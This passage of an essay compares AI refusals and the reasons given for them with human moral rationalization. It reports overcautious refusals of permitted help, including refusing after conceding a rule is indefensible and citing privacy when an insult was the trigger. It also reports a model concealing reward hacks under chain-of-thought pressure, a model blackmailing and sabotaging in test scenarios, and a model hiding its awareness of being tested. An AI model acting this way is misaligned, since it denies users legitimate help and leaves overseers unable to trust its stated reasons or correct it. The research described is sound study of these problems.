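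| Model | Scenarios where the verdict changed | Scenarios where the ethical label changed | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Madur concludes that reasoning changes the rationale's label more often than the verdict. Haidt would expect this pattern, but some of it may be noise. When a model answered the same scenario three times in the same mode, its label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and its verdict varied in 0 to 7. Labels therefore seem less stable than verdicts even when the mode stays the same. Claude's 1% is also weak evidence about what reasoning can do, because 33 tokens (words or parts of words) is only a sentence or two.

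Reasoning may do more in difficult cases. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with it. But Madur chose those scenarios because the models disagreed, so a second round of answers would probably have brought them somewhat closer even without reasoning. Reasoning also made some models more consistent when only a detail such as a person's race or age changed. DeepSeek gave conflicting verdicts in three of ten such stories without reasoning and in one with it. The sample is tiny, but this kind of correction would have helped the students who judged Tyrone and Chip differently.

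The Czech replications suggest that people's moral verdicts are also hard to change by argument in the laboratory. Humans and AI systems therefore look fairly similar on this point, although the experiments are too different to compare the rates.

### Refusing after conceding the point

A warehouse bans workers from drinking water between breaks, even in a heatwave. A worker asks an AI assistant how to smuggle a bottle of water past his supervisor. The assistant agrees that nobody could defend the ban, but still declines to help. Its refusal resembles moral dumbfounding in humans, though that label may not fit.

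Pattison and colleagues, who found that models refuse most requests of this kind, come close to that conclusion when they write that the models' "normative competence is consistently overridden." Their study doesn't show how often models concede as much as this assistant does, but some models evidently criticise a rule and then refuse to help anyone get around it.

Critics of the human experiments would ask what else the assistant accepts. It may follow an unstated general principle against helping people evade rules, even bad ones. If so, showing that this ban is indefensible doesn't answer its objection, just as reminding students about the contraception didn't answer someone who thought incest breaks a moral norm.

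Such a rule could be reasonable. An assistant can't check whether the warehouse bans water or what the worker wants to get past his supervisor, and someone with worse intentions could tell the same story. Astuti and Bloch thought that the Virginia students were defending the rule against incest while the interviewer kept asking about Julie and Mark. The assistant's reason for refusing might likewise support the general rule and not depend on this warehouse's ban. But that could also be only the developers' reason for training the assistant to refuse, and play no part in how the assistant handles the request.

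By Royzman's standard, the assistant would only have to endorse the general rule when someone suggests it. That standard is too lenient, because an assistant may agree with a suggestion that had nothing to do with its refusal, as Pat did with the surfing competition. McHugh's standard requires the objector to state the reason unprompted and, in the stricter version, to apply it consistently. As a group, the models did not consistently apply a rule without exceptions, since they helped with about a quarter of the requests to evade bad rules. They helped most often when whoever made the rule had no right to make it (32.9%), and least often when the rule was sound but the user had a compelling reason to break it (22.7%).

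Models that make exceptions may still have a principle, just as someone who tolerates rugby may still care about harm. They might follow a rule such as "don't help people evade rules unless whoever made the rules lacked the authority." Averages can also hide differences between models. All five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules, which is close to what a nearly exceptionless rule would produce. But a crude reaction to any mention of getting around a rule would produce similar numbers.

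The refusal might come from a general rule against evasion, from a worry that the worker will lose his job, or from a reaction to the word "smuggle". Each explanation predicts a different pattern of refusals, so researchers could tell them apart by changing the worker's request one detail at a time and sending each version many times.

| Version of the request | General rule against evasion | Worry about his job | Reaction to "smuggle" |
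|---|---|---|---|
| No ban: he wants to smuggle the bottle past a colleague who keeps drinking his water | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| The ban stays, but a union agreement means nobody can punish him | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |
| The ban stays, but he asks how to "take" the bottle past his supervisor | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |

If the results matched the first pattern, and the assistant also refused differently worded requests to help people evade other rules, that would be good evidence that it follows a general rule. If it refused every version and cited a new objection each time, it would look much more like a person who has no reason but is determined not to give in. Even then, it might have two or more grounds that would each be enough for it to refuse, so the researchers would have to remove several at once before drawing that conclusion.

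Suppose the assistant objects because of a general rule but tells the worker that it is worried about his job. It has a reason and misreports it, so finding the rule wouldn't show that its explanation is faithful. People can be in a similar position, like those who judged Ned and Oscar differently but couldn't say why. Dumbfounding and unfaithfulness therefore need separate tests.

### Learned from human text

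Models learned to write moral justifications from text that people wrote. If they have simply copied how people explain themselves, we should expect their justifications to resemble people's, and the resemblance tells us little about how the models make moral judgments.

Imitation probably explains how AI systems word their reasons, but people borrow reasons too. Young children, for example, cite punishment as the reason an act is wrong even when they would condemn it anyway. Learning explanations from other people is therefore part of the structure of human objections.

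The borrowed explanations fit people better than models, though. Someone who says that good grades made an applicant seem intelligent is usually right, because the common explanation describes how people judge each other. When a model explains its addition by saying it carried the one, it has borrowed a description of how schoolchildren add, which is false of the model. Borrowed explanations should therefore be wrong more often for models than for people, especially where a model's workings differ most from ours. This is a weakness in premise 3, because two systems can explain themselves in the same way without being equally reliable.

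Another version of the objection is that models have copied the language of morality without any moral reasoning behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* leans toward this view with its hypothesis of moral ventriloquism, but simple copying doesn't fit its own results very well. The study placed 86% of the models' answers in Kohlberg's top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of human adults, so the models don't sound like the average person. The researchers suspect that training rewards answers that invoke rights and universal principles. Some of the gap may also arise because people argue more loftily in writing than in interviews.

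Yu and colleagues give the best reply to this version. The internal patterns they found for moral concerns such as care and fairness were already present in models that had been through only the initial training on large amounts of text, and later training modified them. The patterns also helped to distinguish Reddit posts that human readers had sorted by moral concern. Altering the patterns changes the models' judgments, so the models have learned more than a way of talking. They may well have learned all of it from human text, but that imitation affects their verdicts, so it no longer counts against the likeness between human and AI objections.

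### No established counterpart of disgust

Many intuitionists think a flash of feeling lies behind a person's condemnation. Researchers have not established that anything comparable lies behind an AI refusal.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that they rated acts as more acceptable when given positive emotional material and less acceptable when given negative material. The effect reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no judgments, and the more capable models were less susceptible. But the effect doesn't require the models to feel anything. Words that people use when they are upset tend to appear near descriptions of bad acts, and a model could learn that association from text. Emotional language may also be informative, since someone's horror at an act is some evidence that the act was bad.

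Premise 3 doesn't depend on disgust, because a moral intuition doesn't have to involve a feeling. McHugh and colleagues think most quick moral judgments come from practice at sorting acts into right and wrong, which is much easier to compare with training on examples. The evidence that unrelated disgust makes people judge more harshly is also weak, so it would be odd to treat disgust as essential to human moral judgment. Someone who thinks a moral objection matters only if the objector feels something will still see a large difference between humans and AI systems, but that doesn't show that the stated reasons are unfaithful.

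### When the reasoning comes first

Many current models write out something like reasons before they object, which few people do before they condemn someone. In Yamaguchi's experiment, this written reasoning strongly influenced whether a model refused. In those cases the model doesn't fit Haidt's picture, in which people reach a verdict first and then look for support.

But a model can write out its reasoning first and still be constructing it to reach an answer it got from elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a calculation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Grace did something similar when she went through the staff handbook looking for a rule that Tom had broken.

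With chain-of-thought, the order of events is therefore a poor guide, and only some reasoning models fit premise 3. The difference between models and people may also be shrinking. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. If models do more of their reasoning out of sight, users will again see mainly a verdict and an explanation, which is all they get from a person.

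### Training the reasons directly

Developers can reward or penalize what a model writes about its reasons, including the reasoning it writes before answering. This can lead the model to give reasons that don't explain its behavior.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes used reward hacks, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended. During training, its open discussion of hacking, measured by how often it used hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce Google's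 approach to safety for the model.

The reasoning looked cleaner as the behavior got worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly steady rate, which is good evidence that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change. The run was small, didn't feed into any released model, and concerned cheating on tasks, not moral refusals. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end.

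The same thing could plausibly happen to objections. A developer might dislike an assistant writing that a manager's insult had made it reluctant to help, and penalise such remarks. The assistant could learn to leave them out while still refusing because of the insult. It would still cite privacy as its reason, but its written reasoning would no longer contain the best clue to the real cause.

People face this kind of pressure too. If a boy says he won't play with a girl because she is poor, and his parents scold him for saying so, he may learn to say that the game is full. But his parents can respond only to what he says and does, and he probably still knows why he turned her away. Developers, by contrast, can train a model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and a single training run affects every copy of the model. They can also use that power to improve matters, as the researchers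 did when they trained models on rationales alone.

Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for an assistant that has learned to refuse and explain itself without anyone directly shaping its explanations to look good. An assistant whose developers have trained it to give approved reasons is more like a witness whose lawyer has coached him to give a respectable motive. People are sometimes coached, but human moral judgment doesn't ordinarily work that way. A user can't tell from a refusal alone which kind of assistant wrote it.

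## What a reason found afterwards is worth

Premise 4 of the argument from human precedent is that a failure AI systems share with ordinary human judgment is no special reason to discount their objections. The obvious reply is that a fault is still a fault when humans share it. Eyewitnesses sometimes pick the wrong person out of a line-up. If face-recognition software made the same mistake equally often, the similarity wouldn't make the software more reliable, and a sensible court would be careful with both.

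The word "special" makes the premise somewhat easier to defend. The premise rules out faulting an assistant for misreporting its reasons while excusing people who do the same, but it allows faulting both. So pointing out that AI systems resemble people isn't enough to defend their objections. A defender also has to show that the reasons people find afterwards have some value, and that whatever gives them value also applies to machines.

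### How a false reason can be useful

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) is the most ambitious defence of rationalization, and it is mainly about actions. When a person acts rationally in the ordinary way, she starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. When she rationalizes, she has already acted, and she invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, then often adopts them. Cushman accepts that they are a fiction, because they didn't cause the act, but he calls it a useful one. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which evolution, experience and culture have shaped to work fairly well. Those instincts, habits and norms therefore contain information that the person may never have put into words.

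For example, a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct. Afterwards she decides that snakes must be dangerous. That belief didn't make her recoil, but it is largely true, and it helps her do things the instinct alone wouldn't, such as keeping her child out of long grass.

She could have come up with a sillier explanation, and Cushman uses a version of Bayes' rule to show why she probably wouldn't:

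P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

The left side is the probability that someone has certain desires (d) and beliefs (b), given her action (a). It is proportional to the probability that a person with those desires and beliefs would act that way, multiplied by how probable those desires and beliefs were to begin with. Believing that snakes bite and believing that snakes shoot crossbows would both explain why she recoiled. But the crossbow belief was very unlikely from the start, so she concludes that she believes snakes bite. Cushman thinks simpler mental processes may come close to this calculation, but he doesn't claim that people actually do it.

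The defence depends on the behaviour having a good source. Cushman describes a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid them simply because of the norm. A mother who concludes that the seafood is dangerous will be mostly right, and she may sensibly decide not to feed it to her baby either. But the taboo also covers some related species that are harmless, and she will be wrong about those. The hypnotised volunteer who decided that Dan was "up to something" also inferred a belief from a reaction, but learned nothing about Dan because the experimenters had planted the reaction.

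An AI refusal probably falls somewhere in between. If insults are more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones, an assistant's learned reaction to "leech" is some evidence of harm, since a manager who calls an employee a leech may be dismissing him out of spite. The refusal therefore suggests that the dismissal might be unfair. But the assistant cited privacy, and the word "leech" is no evidence about privacy, so the reason it gave doesn't convey even the limited information in its reaction.

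In *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, one of the commentaries published with Cushman's article, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) accept that rationalizing sometimes gives people truer beliefs. But they think it helps mostly by making people more predictable, and therefore more attractive as partners in cooperation. When Grace blames Tom for taking leave just before a deadline, her colleagues will expect her not to do it herself and to object if somebody else does. If that is the benefit, whether she sticks to her reason matters much more than whether it was what actually made her angry at Tom.

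Stafford's *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* questions the evidence instead. Some of it can be explained without rationalisation. In a classic experiment, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and afterwards value the chosen one more, but they may have slightly preferred it all along. Cushman also cites a better experiment, in which researchers tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more, although no preference of theirs had produced the "choice". This is good evidence that people sometimes adjust their desires to fit what they think they did, but liking Greece a little more is a much smaller change than acquiring a moral principle.

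Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, stresses that rationalization is sincere and argues that this gives it two benefits. The pressure to be consistent leads people to work out which reasons are good ones to act on, and people establish meaningful patterns in their lives. A man might refuse his brother a loan because he is irritated with him, but sincerely explain that he doesn't lend money to family. If his sister asks for a loan a month later, he has to think about whether to refuse her too or decide that his rule was a bad one. If he refuses her because of the rule, it has become his real reason, which it wasn't when he refused his brother. The liberal students who rejected sacrificing Tyrone and then rejected sacrificing Chip may have done something similar.

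Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a more social defence in 2011. They argued that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and assessing the reasons they offer in return. As Cushman describes their view, most reasoning is a kind of rationalization. Someone who looks only for points on her own side isn't malfunctioning, because the person she is arguing with will look for points on the other side. Her reasons don't have to be faithful for this defence to hold, but her listener must be able to reject them and willing to try.

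### What rationalizing costs

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, conclude that rationalization harms knowledge more than it helps. They use the word more narrowly than most. In their sense, a person rationalizes when something irrelevant to the truth of a conclusion, such as self-interest, makes her favor it and then biases her search for support. They don't object to finding reasons after reaching a conclusion, which is often respectable.

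Their main example is Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices and walks off with it. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that a couple of his papers were wet last week, and that everyone else keeps the money when this happens. If she had seen another customer do it, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

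Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for spotting such cases. Would Dana have kept her conclusion if these particular reasons hadn't been available? Would she have found the reasons good enough if she hadn't wanted the money? They treat the answers as symptoms, because even a biased person sometimes finds an excellent reason, and sometimes has to give up the conclusion for lack of a plausible reason. The manager has already asked the assistant something like the second question, and once the insult was gone, the assistant no longer treated the private facts as a reason to refuse.

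Rationalizing leads to overconfidence, since a biased search makes a conclusion look better supported than it is. It also makes criticism ineffective. If a friend proved to Dana that last week's papers were dry, she would find another excuse, because her belief never depended on the wet papers. Her self-criticism would fail for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also worry about distrust. People notice rationalization more readily in others than in themselves, so both sides of a disagreement can end up dismissing each other.

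One reply is that an argument's origins don't matter if other people can test it. According to a famous story, the structure of benzene came to a chemist in a dream, and it was still correct. But moral arguments are harder to test than chemical ones, and if most people in a community share a bias, weak arguments for the conclusion they favor may survive. This is a problem for anyone who relies on listeners to filter out bad reasons. It could be worse with AI assistants, because many people consult the same assistant separately and may never compare what it told them.

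In a blog post written with Schwitzgebel, Ellis (2016) raises another possible defence, that intuition may be more trustworthy than reasoning on moral questions. If so, a search for reasons that always ends up where intuition started may do little harm. In their paper, Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that looking for an argument to support an intuition isn't rationalization in their sense when the person is justified in trusting that intuition. Someone might be rightly certain that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person for his organs, and only later work out why. I think this is right, but like Cushman's defence, it depends on the verdict having come from somewhere reliable.

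### What draft boards asked of objectors

Some institutions have to decide what to do about people who refuse on moral grounds. In the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, local draft boards decided which men had to serve in the armed forces. Federal law excused a man from combat if his religious training and belief led him to conscientiously oppose taking part in war in any form. In Witmer v. United States (1955), the Supreme Court held that the ultimate issue in these cases was the man's sincerity, which it called "purely a subjective question."

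United States v. Seeger (1965) widened the kinds of belief that could qualify someone as a conscientious objector. Congress had defined religious belief in terms of a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger left open whether he believed in one, but professed a faith in goodness and virtue for their own sakes. The Court ruled in his favor, holding that a sincere belief could qualify if it filled the same place in a person's life that God fills in an orthodox believer's. Draft boards had to decide whether an objector "truly held" a belief, and could not reject it because they found it incomprehensible or thought it false.

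Nobody can observe a belief directly, so draft boards relied on evidence such as what a man had said at different times, how he had lived and how he came across in person. Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness, lost his case on such evidence. He first sought a deferment for farm work and offered to contribute to the war effort through it. He then claimed exemption both as a minister and as a conscientious objector. The Court thought these shifting claims gave the authorities enough reason to doubt him.

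A person can be sincere about his reasons and still be wrong about what caused his belief. Suppose a man tells his draft board that he can't kill because every life belongs to God. He doesn't know that he came to this belief because he idolized an uncle who had refused to fight, and that he would have enlisted if the uncle had been a proud soldier. His explanation leaves out the main cause of his objection, but he believes every word of it and has arranged his life around it, so the board should excuse him. The board would care about causes only as evidence of sincerity. If he had never mentioned God until the week he received his draft notice, fear would be the likelier explanation, and the board might reasonably doubt that he held the belief at all.

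This gives premise 4 some support, since American law respected objections without checking that the objectors' reasons were faithful. But the boards were deciding whether to make a man act against his deepest convictions. They didn't have to agree with him about war, and excusing him gave nobody else a reason to believe what he said about it. The same treatment would make sense for an AI system only if it had convictions that deserved protecting.

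### What sincerity could mean for a model

A model might count as sincere when what it writes matches what it internally represents. Researchers have started to compare the two. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of internal activity in words, and another copy to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. They supported these findings with other methods.

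In principle, someone could use the same technique on an assistant that registers an insult and then writes about privacy. But the training rewarded descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true, so a description could itself be plausible and wrong. Leaving something out also isn't always insincere, since a person who suspects that an interviewer is testing her doesn't have to say so.

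Another test is consistency, which the draft boards also looked for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants its Claude models to behave. The trained models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. A draft board would have held that against a man, because someone who changes his story is probably hiding what he really thinks. It is less clear that a model has one real view to hide, since it may just have learned to answer the two questions differently.

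Draft boards also looked at how an objector lived. For a model, the equivalent is whether it acts on its stated reasons in other situations. Researchers can test this without settling whether models have beliefs.

### Whether stated reasons bind later conduct

The man who refused his brother a loan remembered what he had said, and so did his family. An assistant's earlier words can also affect what it writes later in the same conversation, because it reads them before writing more. But unless it has some form of memory, it starts the next conversation without them. Developers generally have to train an assistant to act on a reason before it will do so in every conversation.

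Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on examples that include ethical reasoning can improve its behavior. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar temptations and didn't give in, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

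The researchers got their most striking result from examples in which a user had the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Although these examples were much less like the tests, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, which had reduced the misbehavior rate to around 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when they skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

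The researchers had turned off the model's extended thinking, so the "reasoning" in these experiments was the explanation a user would see, which is the same kind of text as the reasons an AI gives when it objects. The results are close to what Cushman describes in people, because the stated reasons shaped later conduct. An important difference is that Cushman's snake-avoider drew a belief from her own behavior, whereas the developers chose which reasons the model would learn.

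The experiments also don't show that the model's reasons became faithful. A model could behave better after studying good explanations and still misreport why it declined a particular request. The reasons may not have caused all of the improvement, either. The researchers produced the better temptation examples by giving the AI extra instructions, such as to be honest or to leave important decisions to humans, so those examples may have differed in other ways too. They say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

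Later the same year, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less encouraging. He reported that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the report by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on situations like the test could improve the test score without improving the results of the separate audit. Even before any of this extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one scenario when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name, which is some reason to doubt its scruples, as it would be with a person.

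Developers can sometimes get a model to act on reasons it has learned to state, but when an assistant gives a user a reason, the user can't assume it will act on that reason next time. This weakens the analogy with people, because much of the case for valuing reasons found afterwards is that people then try to live up to them.

### Four uses of one stated reason

The assistant cited privacy, but an insult had triggered its refusal. How much this matters depends on how someone wants to use the stated reason.

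| Use | Does the reason have to be faithful? | What happens with the dismissal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the objection is right | No, if the reader can assess the reason | The letter would tell the employee only his own name, job and late arrivals, so the manager can see that privacy is a poor reason |
| Predicting the next refusal | Usually | The manager expects a refusal whenever he names an employee, but gets one when he is rude |
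| Answering the objection | Yes, to change the assistant's response | He offers to take out the dates, which doesn't deal with the trigger |
| Correcting the system | Yes, if the developer relies on it | The developer adds training examples about personal data, and the assistant still reacts to insults |

Premise 4 is strongest in the first row. If the request had contained medical records, the manager should have acted on the privacy objection, whatever had triggered it. The same goes for a good argument from Grace, even if she makes it only because Tom mocked her.

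But people often accept an objection without assessing the reason. Suppose the assistant had said that the letter would break employment law in a country the manager knows nothing about. He might drop the letter because he assumes the assistant noticed a legal problem. He would be treating the refusal as testimony, and its cause would matter a great deal, because a refusal triggered by an insult is no evidence about employment law.

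A faithful reason helps predict what an assistant will refuse, but it may not be enough, because the assistant can have other triggers that didn't come up this time. An unfaithful reason can also predict refusals well if the feature it cites usually appears alongside the real trigger. Anyone who can send the assistant a few hundred test requests will probably learn more from the pattern of refusals than from its explanations. Most users can't do that, so they have only the stated reason to rely on.

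The manager can show that the privacy objection is mistaken by pointing out that the employee already knows his own name. But to get the assistant to drop its refusal, he needs to know what the refusal depends on. Otherwise he may rebut the privacy argument and get another objection, as the friend did after proving to Dana that the newspapers were dry. A faithful reason can also be misused. If the assistant admitted that it had reacted to the word "leech", a spiteful manager whose request did contain medical records would know which word to delete.

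Developers rely least on the assistant's explanation, because they can vary the request or look inside the model, but they also do the most damage if they believe a false one. Lindsey reports that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context led to its decision. He worries that a model's written reasoning will reveal less of this in future.

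Once they know that the insult triggered the refusal, they can train the assistant on well-explained examples until it ignores rudeness and objects when a letter really would expose private facts. Nobody can do this with Grace. If the training worked, "this would compromise his privacy" would be a faithful reason the next time the assistant gave it, but it would still be a false explanation of the refusal the manager got.
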